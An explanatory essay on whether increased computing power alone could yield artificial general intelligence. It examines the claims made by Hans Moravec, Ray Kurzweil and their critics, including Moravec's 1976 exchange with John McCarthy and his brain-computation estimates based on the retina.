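# Would More Computation Alone Produce Artificial General Intelligence? The Claim and Who Has Made It

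## What the claim says and how it can be read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. Older texts use the terms "strong AI" or "human-level AI". Since the 1970s, a number of engineers and futurists have linked its arrival to the speed of computers. They argue that computers get faster at a fairly steady rate and the brain's capacity is finite, so computers should eventually match it. The strongest version of this idea, the sufficiency claim, is that more computation will produce AGI without any new ideas about software. Critics most often attribute it to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author.

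To count as AGI, a system must be able to learn and do roughly the range of things people can, though it does not have to match them in every respect. Sotala (2007), in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, contrasts this with a calculator, which multiplies far better than any human but could not be trained as an accountant.

### Terms

Computation means the number of elementary operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, that a machine performs in total or per second. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result, such as long division. A program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can carry out. The machine and the program can improve independently. Engineers can build a faster chip without changing any programs, and a programmer can find a way to get the same answer on an old machine in half the steps.

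Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, concerns only hardware. Strictly, as a writer for Skepchick explains, it is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that manufacturers can cheaply fit on a chip doubles about every two years. In debates about AI, the name mostly refers more loosely to growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing a book by Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in 1999, described the law as a doubling of computing power for the same price every two years.

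Others give faster rates. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, puts the growth of computing power at 60% a year, or a doubling about every eighteen months. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, says the doubling time fell from two years in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s to eighteen months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. A millionfold increase, which is about twenty doublings, would take forty years at the slowest of these rates and twenty at the fastest.

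### Three readings

Someone who says that AGI depends on faster computers may mean only that computation is necessary for it, not that it is sufficient. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence before there was hardware as powerful as a human brain. He allowed one exception, which he thought far-fetched, that the right program on a weaker machine might produce a slow mind. Even this weaker claim had opponents. Moravec (1998) recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and others had not believed that greater computing power was necessary, and that generations of students adopted their attitude.

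The pacing claim goes further and holds that computation sets the speed of progress, because people will find the software once machines are fast enough. Similarly, a baker working out a new recipe will find a good one much sooner with an oven that bakes ten loaves a day than with one that takes all day over each loaf, though somebody still has to taste each loaf and decide what to change. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, states the claim as an observation that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

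The writer William Hertling defends the pacing claim with the history of flight. He argues that the Wright brothers succeeded when they did because engines had finally become powerful enough for their weight. He credits them with some advances in control, but thinks somebody else would have flown within a few years if they had not. The analogy illustrates the claim well but is weaker as an argument, because Hertling says people already understood the principles of aerodynamics well when the engines arrived, and he grants that nobody understands how general learning works. For AI, the pacing claim therefore needs an extra premise, that fast machines help people discover the principles as well as apply them.

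The sufficiency claim is that existing programs, or very simple ones, would become generally intelligent on a large enough machine, without anyone needing to understand intelligence. People do sometimes defend this outright. In *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, ridiculed the inference "Moore's Law hence AI!" One reader replied that the argument was not weak, because with enough hardware even the algorithms already known should produce something like AGI. Another objected that the whole visible universe probably could not supply the computation for the method in question.

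Each reading needs different evidence. The objection that nobody understands general learning is a serious one against the sufficiency claim. It has little force against the pacing claim, whose supporters expect people to gain that understanding later, with better machines. A person can also accept that computation is necessary while believing that AGI will never come.

### How the readings get mixed

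In much of the public argument, one side attacks the sufficiency claim while the other defends one of the two weaker claims. In January 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that some people wrongly think AGI is just a matter of getting more computing power, and that no amount of it will be enough until someone works out how general learning works. Hertling answered that nobody knowledgeable about AI thinks Moore's law will "spontaneously create AI". In his view, it sets a pace for the field, and knowing when processing power will match the brain helps a great deal in predicting when advanced AI will come. Both men agree that general learning is an unsolved problem, but Zuckerberg's passage does not discuss whether hardware can help predict when someone will solve it.

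Searle and Kurzweil disagreed about what Kurzweil had claimed. In his review, Searle asked why an increase in computing power should "automatically" generate intelligence, and answered on Kurzweil's behalf that brute force (trying very many possibilities instead of using insight) can solve any solvable problem. He immediately added that Kurzweil admitted brute force is not enough by itself and that one also needs the formulas that underlie intelligence. Kurzweil protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this was a caricature. He wrote that adequate computing power is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and that his main thesis was that people are learning how to organise it by studying the brain.

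Searle replied that the book contained almost nothing about how the brain works and a great deal about superior hardware. That is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that Kurzweil held the sufficiency claim. Searle's main argument was that even if computers did everything Kurzweil said they would, this would not make them conscious. That leaves open whether more computation would produce a system that can do what people do, which is all that AGI requires.

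Short quotations add to the confusion. Armstrong quotes a sentence in which Vinge bases his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years largely on the trend in hardware. Read alone, it looks like the sufficiency claim, but later in the same essay Vinge says that devising the software will probably be "a tricky process", with many false starts, and that self-aware machines may therefore not arrive until hardware is substantially more powerful than the brain. Armstrong also quotes a 1977 passage in which Moravec supposes that the hardware will be ready in ten years and, separately, that software "keeps pace". Armstrong rightly objects that there is no common scale on which to compare the two, and that anyone who thinks software important should try to model its progress. But that is an objection to a second premise that Moravec left unsupported, and someone who held the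 sufficiency claim would not have needed a second premise.

### The same program, sooner

The basic argument against the sufficiency claim is that a faster machine runs the same program sooner but does not enable it to do anything it could not do before.

Merge sort, a common method for putting a list of names in alphabetical order, splits the list into halves, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. For a list of *n* names it needs roughly *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons, where log₂ *n* is the number of halvings needed to reach single names. A million names take about twenty halvings, so sorting them takes about 20 million comparisons. A machine that makes a million comparisons a second finishes in about twenty seconds. A machine a million times faster produces the same list in about twenty millionths of a second.

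The faster machine could also sort about 500 billion names in the original twenty seconds. The essayist Gwern notes that the computation needed for sorting grows slowly enough that one can sort almost any amount of data in a feasible time. But however long the program runs, it will only sort. It will not identify two spellings as belonging to one person, or translate the names into another script.

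Vinge made the same point about minds. He imagined someone running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Believers in AGI have often accepted the argument. A reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page that defends the prospect of machines rapidly improving their own intelligence, describes people as amassing vast computing capacity without yet understanding "the algorithmic keys to general intelligence".

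### Programs that do better with more computation

The sorting example favors the critic because sorting has a right answer, which the slow machine already finds. Many other programs run out of time before they reach the best answer, and with more computation they find a better one.

Chess is the standard case. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, according to Searle's review. This let it follow possible moves and replies about twelve levels deep, and in some positions as far as forty moves. It scored each final position with a formula its programmers had built from some 8,000 factors, such as the loss of a queen or the freedom of the pieces to move, and chose the move that led to the best score. A good human player might consider a few hundred positions.

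On a machine a million times faster, such a program would search further ahead and usually choose better moves. If thirty moves are open at every turn, each further level multiplies the work by thirty, so a millionfold gain in speed adds about four levels (30⁴ is 810,000). Skipping lines that cannot affect the choice may double that number. The scoring formula stays the same, and the program still cannot play bridge.

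Blind search gains even less from added computation. Suppose a program has to find the right setting of a row of on-off switches by trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so a machine twice as fast can handle only one more switch in the same time. Mind Matters, a site critical of AI, gives the example of a search over 100,000 bits that takes a year. A machine twice as fast could search 100,001 bits in that time. By the same arithmetic, a machine a million times as fast could search about 100,020. Mind Matters wrongly extends this argument to the training of deep-learning systems (networks with many layers of adjustable numbers). Training changes the numbers step by step in whatever direction reduces the error, rather than trying every combination.

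The basic argument is weakest for learning programs. To build a program that reads handwritten digits, for example, programmers write a procedure that adjusts numbers based on examples, and this procedure produces the digit reader. With more computation, the procedure can go through more examples or adjust more numbers, and the resulting reader often makes fewer mistakes. A faster machine still runs the same learning procedure sooner, but we can't infer much from that about the reader it produces, since nobody wrote the reader by hand.

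None of this shows that more computation alone would produce AGI. More computation can make a program that reads digits more accurate without giving it any other ability, and AGI requires a broad range of abilities as well as skill. We need to ask more exactly which programs improve with computation, how much a given increase improves them, and whether the improvement extends to tasks that the programmers never had in mind. We can calculate the answers for sorting and blind search, but for learning programs we can find them only by experiment. The scaling hypothesis in deep learning is a conjecture about how those experiments will turn out.

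### The usual names, and what to ask of them

Both Kurzweil and Moravec published dates derived from hardware, which largely explains why the sufficiency claim is associated with them. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that his date of 2045 for the singularity, a radical break in human history brought on by machine intelligence, appears to rest largely on extrapolation from hardware and a guess at how much machine computation would cause a large disruption. A review of one of Moravec's books in The New York Review of Books describes how he started from the computing done by the human retina and predicted "human equivalence" in forty years.

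Critics concluded that these two men thought hardware alone was sufficient. Econlib (2010) relayed the complaint that raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems, with Kurzweil as the example, and a reader objected that Kurzweil's singularity "is not just computation". Some who expected AGI also distanced themselves from him. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, insisted that the case for AGI did not depend on Kurzweil's predictions. But a date read off a hardware curve is ambiguous, because it could come from someone who holds the sufficiency claim or from someone who holds the pacing claim and expects human programmers to do the rest.

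Arguments for the claim differ in what the added computation is supposed to do and where the software is supposed to come from. The computation might run a finished program at a useful speed, simulate a brain, let researchers try more experiments, or search for the program itself. On the source of the software, Hertling divides those who stress Moore's law into people who would copy the brain's structure by brute-force simulation and people who expect to invent their own techniques with similar computing needs. Sotala and McCabe add simulated evolution, in which a powerful enough computer might produce a mind without anyone having to understand it.

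The claim can also rest on large unstated assumptions, such as how much computing a brain does. Vinge reports that participants in an August 1992 workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", broadly agreed that a machine could have a mind but disagreed about the brain's computing power. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, so the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap closes in about fifteen years and a ten-billionfold gap in about fifty.

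## Moravec's 1976 essay on raw power and McCarthy's reply

Hans Moravec wrote the essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, dated 12 May 1976, while he was a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford. He argued that the computers AI researchers used were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system, and that this explained much of the field's disappointing progress. McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas rather than computing power, and by the end of the month he had typed a page of comments doubting the essay's conclusions.

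### Intelligence evolved more than once

Moravec began with animals to show that intelligence is easier to make than people assume. Vertebrates and mollusks both descend from something like a hydra, which has a double layer of cells and a simple net of nerves, and each line later produced clever animals. He described a film in which an octopus found a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl, returned to its lair several times, and finally wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork and pulled. Crows come from a line that split from ours about 300 million years ago, and they can intuitively recognize numbers up to seven, while people can do so only up to three or four. Birds also do their more advanced learning in parts of the forebrain that mammals lack, so Moravec counted them as another case in which intelligence evolved independently.

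The most intelligent animals all have many neurons. Moravec's figures are a thousand neurons for a slug or worm, a million for a bee, a billion for seeing images, and a hundred billion for near-human behavior.

He also thought that evolution had used a time-saving method that engineers could copy. Finding the best arrangement of many parts by trial takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parts, but building subassemblies first and then combining them takes far less. For example, a design with thirty yes-or-no choices has about a billion possible versions. If the choices can be settled in six groups of five, each group has 32 options, which makes 192 trials, and planning how the six groups fit together might add another 64. The result will be less efficient than the best possible design but ready much sooner. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), a revised version of the essay,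 Moravec concluded that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

This is a good argument that AGI is possible. It is much less useful for estimating how long people would need to build it, because evolution took place over two billion years and a whole planet, and Moravec did not estimate how much computing it would take to imitate that.

In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy agreed with the "general optimism" but objected to some of the biology. He wrote that evolution cannot reach some possible designs, so the presence of nerve nets in animals is no argument for nerve nets. He then wondered whether he had misunderstood Moravec, and he probably had, since Moravec was comparing neurons with hormones as a way of carrying signals. McCarthy also wrote that evolution apparently spent most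 of its two billion years on lower forms of life, perhaps on single cells. If anything, this supports Moravec, because it means the later step from simple animals to large brains was comparatively quick.

### Power first, aerodynamics later

Moravec next drew an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had always shown that flight was possible, but early aircraft such as Langley's steam-powered machines had too little power for their weight. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote, even a shingle. He argued that people can best refine the aerodynamics after some experience with poor aeroplanes.

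The argument around the slogan is about the order in which to do the work, though the slogan alone sounds like the sufficiency claim. Hertling's later version of the analogy left open how anyone would come to understand intelligence, whereas Moravec argued that people learn the principles faster from a clumsy working machine than from theory alone.

He described several ways this would happen in AI. Researchers could run competing schemes that were too slow for existing machines, and the results would often suggest improvements, some of them revolutionary. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, could use much more computation to make those instructions efficient, saving human labor. Programs like MACSYMA, an MIT system for symbolic algebra and calculus, would speed up theoretical work. All these gains would also improve the tools, an early form of the idea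 that AI systems could do AI research. Moravec expected the intermediate results to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". The process would end in systems as clever as any that theorists could design, "but sooner, because more of the labor has been done by machines".

This is the pacing claim, as the word "sooner" shows. In the 1977 version, Moravec supported it with an example from his own work. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures, or hours of computing, to tell whether a change had helped. He could not reasonably try other ideas that would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred, because a typical test would have taken days or weeks. Some of these ideas needed hardly any new programming, such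 as taking pictures more often than every two feet.

The vehicle is a convincing example of how a slow computer can hold up research on one problem, but the history of the field gave Moravec less support. He wrote in 1976 that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results had been "embarrassingly sparse". He took this as a sign that the machines were still far too weak, but a critic could just as well conclude that speed was not the main obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec remembered the period differently, writing that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for twenty years. If so, the meager results are not evidence for or against his view, because researchers had not yet tried more powerful computers.

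Chess was Moravec's best example of progress through faster computers. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a machine ten to twenty times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. In *The Endless Frontier and the Thinking Machine* (1978), an article about space and intelligent machines, Moravec attributed much of the program's success to the computer. McCarthy, by contrast, complained in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. He expected that better understanding would let programs play as well with far less computation.

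### Two estimates of the gap

The standard machine in AI laboratories was the PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Moravec compared it with the nervous system in two ways.

Moravec's first estimate is for vision. Neurons near the optic nerve apply simple operations to the whole image, such as finding edges. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so Moravec treated the image as a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, so he estimated that it performs a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which gives 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel image.

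A carefully written PDP-10 program needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, so it would need 160 seconds for a million pixels. The machine was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then cut the factor to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Later writers sometimes leave out this reduction. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, gives only the 1.6 million figure.

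McCarthy wanted a larger reduction than a factor of sixteen. His objection was brief but important, because the size of the reduction depends on how much work a well-designed program can skip. How far the hardware fell short was therefore partly a question about software, and the two men disagreed on that question.

For the second estimate, Moravec needed a measure of computing power that would apply to any device. He chose one from information theory, on the grounds that things which compute a lot change state in complicated and unexpected ways. If a device can move to any of *N* equally likely states in a time *t*, its computing power is

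log₂ *N* / *t* bits per second.

A rock scores close to zero because it is highly predictable. In a millionth of a second, a PDP-10 can carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast registers for intermediate results) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, which is 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits per second. But different sequences of instructions often lead to the same state. Moravec corrected for this by assuming that the order of the million instructions in a second never matters, which subtracts log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million bits. This left 8.5 million, which he raised to a limit of 10⁷ bits per second to allow for data coming in from disks.

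Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second. This gives a power of 40 × 10⁹ bits per thousandth of a second, or 40 × 10¹² bits per second, which is about four million times the figure for the PDP-10. Moravec gave the ratio as "about a million".

The second estimate is weak because it measures how many states a device could reach and ignores whether any of them are useful. Forty billion coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score as high as a brain. The estimate also compares all the ways of connecting a brain's neurons with the programs that can run on a computer whose wiring is fixed. Moravec acknowledged that this mismatch accounted for much of the difference. He calculated that a processor of 100,000 switching devices could reach 10¹² bits per second, only forty times less than the brain, if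 engineers could rewire it for each new task.

In 1978 Moravec pointed out that the two estimates are consistent, because the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain and 100,000 is a tenth of a million. The match is not strong evidence, since reasonable changes to the assumptions could move either figure by a factor of ten or more. His better-known later forecasts start from a more careful calculation of what the retina does.

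### Human equivalence for a million dollars

Moravec next worked out when anyone could afford a million PDP-10s. The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as manufacturers put cheap processors into stoves, washing machines and cars, and then tenfold in the five years after that. In 1976, $1,000 bought the parts for a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. A thousandfold fall would bring that down to a million dollars, "putting human equivalence within reach" in about 1986. If prices had kept falling at the earlier rate, the computers would have cost ten million dollars in 1986.

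A million separate computers would be of little use, so nearly half the essay is about connecting and programming them. Moravec proposed a switching network through which any processor could send messages to any other, and he sketched versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol that would split a job among many processors. He expected people to write the programs, and he thought a good high-level language that gave programmers access to the raw power was probably the quickest route to human equivalence. He described his own software outlines as "only partly baked".

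The hardware Moravec forecast did not arrive on time. According to his later account, the computers available for AI and robotics rose above 1 MIPS only from about 1990, although they had become much cheaper by then. The failed forecast counts against his reading of the computer market, but it does not test whether software would have followed the hardware, because no AI researcher in 1986 had a machine as powerful as he had in mind.

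### Two days for one picture

The essay comes closest to the sufficiency claim just after the passage on flight, where Moravec wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" but that they were impractical on existing machines. Researchers therefore had to look for methods that needed less computation, he wrote, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". If he was right, most AI problems could have been solved with sufficiently powerful hardware alone.

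He did not list the solutions. His meaning is clear for chess, where a program could in principle follow every line of play to the end. It is much harder to say what the known brute-force method was for understanding a story or using common sense.

McCarthy called the statement "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures against it. If one operation on a million-pixel picture takes 160 seconds, a thousand operations take 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model of the PDP-10, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Anyone with a brute-force solution to vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture.

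This is the best argument in the exchange because it separates speed from knowledge. A computer a million times too slow to steer by sight can still analyze one photograph over a weekend, if somebody knows what program to run. Moravec softened another remark that McCarthy had disputed. He had written that modern man was "probably not" the most individually intelligent animal, and in the 1977 version he changed "probably" to "perhaps". But he kept the sentence about brute force word for word, and he offered no demonstration.

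McCarthy's argument does not refute the pacing claim, though. People have to run a vision program many times to develop it, as Moravec did with his vehicle. If each picture takes two days, a test on thirty pictures takes nearly two months. McCarthy could be right that nobody had the program, but slow machines could still be a large part of the reason, as Moravec argued.

### What McCarthy thought was missing

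McCarthy's main doubt was about whether the AI ideas of the time were good enough. He saw "no guarantee" that they would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed.

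These views are compatible, because a program that runs on a small computer may exist and still be so hard to find that people would reach AGI sooner with a large one. But McCarthy concedes most of what Moravec needs for the pacing claim. They still disagreed about how much of the work was already done. Moravec thought that researchers had workable methods but lacked the computing power to run them, while McCarthy thought that they might not have the right methods.

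McCarthy still held his view three decades later. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He believed that if a program needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. He liked to joke about the shortage of ideas. Moravec remembered him asking for two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version from 1978 with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

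McCarthy had no more proof for this than Moravec had for his brute-force solutions, since he could not produce the program that would make a PDP-10 intelligent. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, Moravec replied that the idea that existing hardware was sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy's "perhaps" suggests he too was less sure about vision.

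*GATE* counts the success of deep learning as partly confirming the view of Moravec and others that human-level AI would need about as much computing power as the brain. That success fits their view better than McCarthy's, but it doesn't show that McCarthy was wrong about what is possible, because a method that needs far less computing power may remain undiscovered.

### Which reading the essay supports

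The essay has new admirers. New Savanna (2026) quotes a letter by Samuel Albanie, a researcher who in 2021 saw a simple system trained with far more computation outperform his own carefully designed methods. Albanie traces what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" to Moravec's essay. The name suggests that computation explains all progress in AI, which is more than Moravec claimed.

Moravec closed by complaining that influential people in the field wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover before anyone built anything. He thought the problems were ones of scale and complexity, which researchers could solve by "incremental improvements and occasional insights into sub-problems". He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction. His mention of insights implies that he did not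 think computing power alone was sufficient.

The later versions make the need for software more explicit. In both *Intelligent Machines* and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), a version for general readers that he revised in 1978, Moravec supposes that software "keeps pace" with hardware, the supposition Armstrong criticized. He supported it only with a parenthetical remark that software should become easier to develop because "big computers are great programming aids". Both also include a thought experiment in which a surgeon moves a person's mind into a machine that has enough power for a human mind but is "dormant now for lack of a program to run". In his other 1978 article, Moravec wrote that a computer able to perform like a human "must be properly programmed", and that how long this would take was "a matter of controversy".

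The texts therefore support the pacing claim and the claim that a great deal of computing power is necessary. People have read more into them partly because Moravec used "human equivalence" both for a machine with the brain's computing power and for a machine that thinks as well as a person, which makes a forecast about the price of hardware easy to mistake for a forecast of AGI.

Moravec recalled in 2004 that in his 1974 plan for a project on the scale of the Apollo program, the growing computer "would be a platform to evolve the algorithms". If he meant that the computer would find the algorithms by automatic search, the plan came close to the sufficiency claim. He may only have meant that researchers would use the computer to develop them, which fits better with the experiments he described in 1976.

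## Moravec's forecasts from the size of the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec replaced his two rough estimates of 1976 with a single calculation based on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He published it in *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of robots, and revised it for his 1998 paper on when hardware would match the brain and for the book *Robot* (1999). McCarthy's disagreement with Moravec was never mainly about how fast computers would become. After seeing a draft of *Mind Children*, he called its extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" in his 1986 notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, and wanted Moravec to be franker about the book's wishful thinking.

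### From the retina to the brain

The retina is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and programs for robot vision do some of the same work. Moravec used this overlap to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. As Moravec explained in 1998, each of the optic nerve's million fibers reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. The retina therefore makes 10 million detections a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one, so a computer that does the retina's job needs

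10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If brain tissue everywhere does as much computing for its size as the retina does, the whole brain is worth

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

Moravec's ratio of brain size to retina size is approximate. He described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A slab a full centimeter square and that thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, and the brain is only 30,000 times as large. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec counted only the tenth of a millimeter of the retina that processes images, which weighs 0.02 grams. That made the brain 75,000 times heavier, and he rounded the resulting estimate of the brain's computing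 power up to 100 million MIPS.

*Mind Children* used the same figure for the retina as Moravec's 1998 paper but put the whole brain at 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec later explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and a total of only 1 trillion. Reaching 10 trillion would require a brain with ten times as many neurons. His method can therefore produce anything from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, depending on how one compares the retina with the brain.

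This hundredfold range shifts the forecast dates by less than seven years if computing power for a given price doubles every year, and by only about thirteen if it doubles every two years.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) contains several readers' objections to the estimate and Moravec's reply to each. The economist Robin Hanson opened the exchange. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical, because it is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He preferred to count signals between cortical columns, which are groups of about 100 neurons. With 100 million columns, each linked to about 1% of the others and sending 100 signals a second, he got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also argued for scaling by neurons instead of volume and mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might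 be ten or a hundred times too small, when scaling by neurons actually makes the figure smaller.

Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a convincing equivalent in software. He thought his figure might be too high, because evolution had strong reasons to pack the retina densely, or too low, because the retina, unlike the rest of the brain, has to be thin and transparent. He rejected counts of signals altogether, arguing that the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He had changed his mind since 1976, when one of his estimates counted how often neurons could switch.

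Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the close match between the two players as support for the estimate. This support is very weak, because nobody had measured how much of Kasparov's brain was useful for chess, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

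More important for the sufficiency claim, Moravec's estimate assumes that somebody has already written a very good program, and gives only the speed a machine would need to run it. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec wrote is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together.

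### Supercomputers and cheap machines

Moravec combined the estimate with a chart of how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. He got these dates:

| Work | Computing needed per second | Supercomputer | Cheap machine | Machines with human abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion operations | before 2010, for $10 million | by 2030, for $1,000 | common by about 2038 |
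| 1998 paper | 100 trillion instructions | by about 2008 | before 2030, for about $1,000 | by about 2050 |
| *Rise of the Robots* (1999) | 100 trillion instructions | no date | about 2030 to 2040 | by 2040 |

Moravec's predicted date for a cheap machine that could match the brain hardly changed between 1988 and 1998. His estimate of the computing power required had grown tenfold, but his newer data showed the price of computing falling faster. In 1999 he thought it would take thirty or forty years to close a millionfold gap in computing power. The yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s would have closed it in twenty, so he seems to have allowed for a slowdown.

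Moravec expected a delay between the first supercomputer fast enough for AGI and AGI itself. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected such machines to go to physicists, while AI researchers would have to wait until the same power was cheap. When a reader, David Villa, suggested spending the money anyway to prove that it could be done, Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that few people outside the field thought it would pay off.

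### What *Mind Children* predicted

Later writers disagree about whether *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI for 2010, 2028 or some later date, and about whether it predicted AI at all or only the hardware.

The earliest date for AI attributed to Moravec, 2010, comes from critics. Moravec himself gave 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain, provided the trend continued. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks that forecasts of this kind never work, wrote an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) in which Moravec projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". The blog Astral Codex Ten gave the same date in 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*. Treating 2010 as his date for AI assumes that AI arrives as soon as any machine is fast enough, which comes close to attributing the sufficiency claim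 to him.

The 2028 date comes from a heading in the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years". Some early readers took this as a forecast of intelligent robots, among them the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's site also puts human equivalence within forty years, in reasoning as well as in perception and movement.

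Others treated Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power as a figure for hardware only. Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, worked out how to reach it with a new Motorola chip. The machine would need 8,192 processors in eight cabinets, about 25 feet long in all, and would cost roughly $32 million. Nagle granted that nobody knew what program would make it intelligent.

The book opens with a forecast, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted in its review: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That points to 2038, eight years after the $1,000 machine. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) treated hardware and software as separate questions. He expected powerful enough hardware in less than fifty years and then asked, "But what about the software". He put robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040.

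*Mind Children* therefore predicted both hardware and AI, with AI most likely in the 2030s. Moravec was less careful with dates in his 1998 reply to Villa, where he described himself as "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", well before the dates in his published forecasts.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers thought these forecasts absurd, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched insects. Moravec answered in the 1998 paper that the field had stalled for thirty of those years. The power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

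According to Moravec's summary of the matching chapter in *Robot*, AI researchers used machines that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $100,000 in the early 1980s, and workstations that cost $10,000 in the late 1980s. Each time computers became ten times cheaper, the researchers spent a tenth as much on them, so their programs had about the same computing power as before. After 1990 there was little left to save, and the power available to each program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

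Results improved over the same years. When common computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs appeared that could read most printed text, using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. In 1995 Navlab V, a vehicle from the same university, crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95% of the time.

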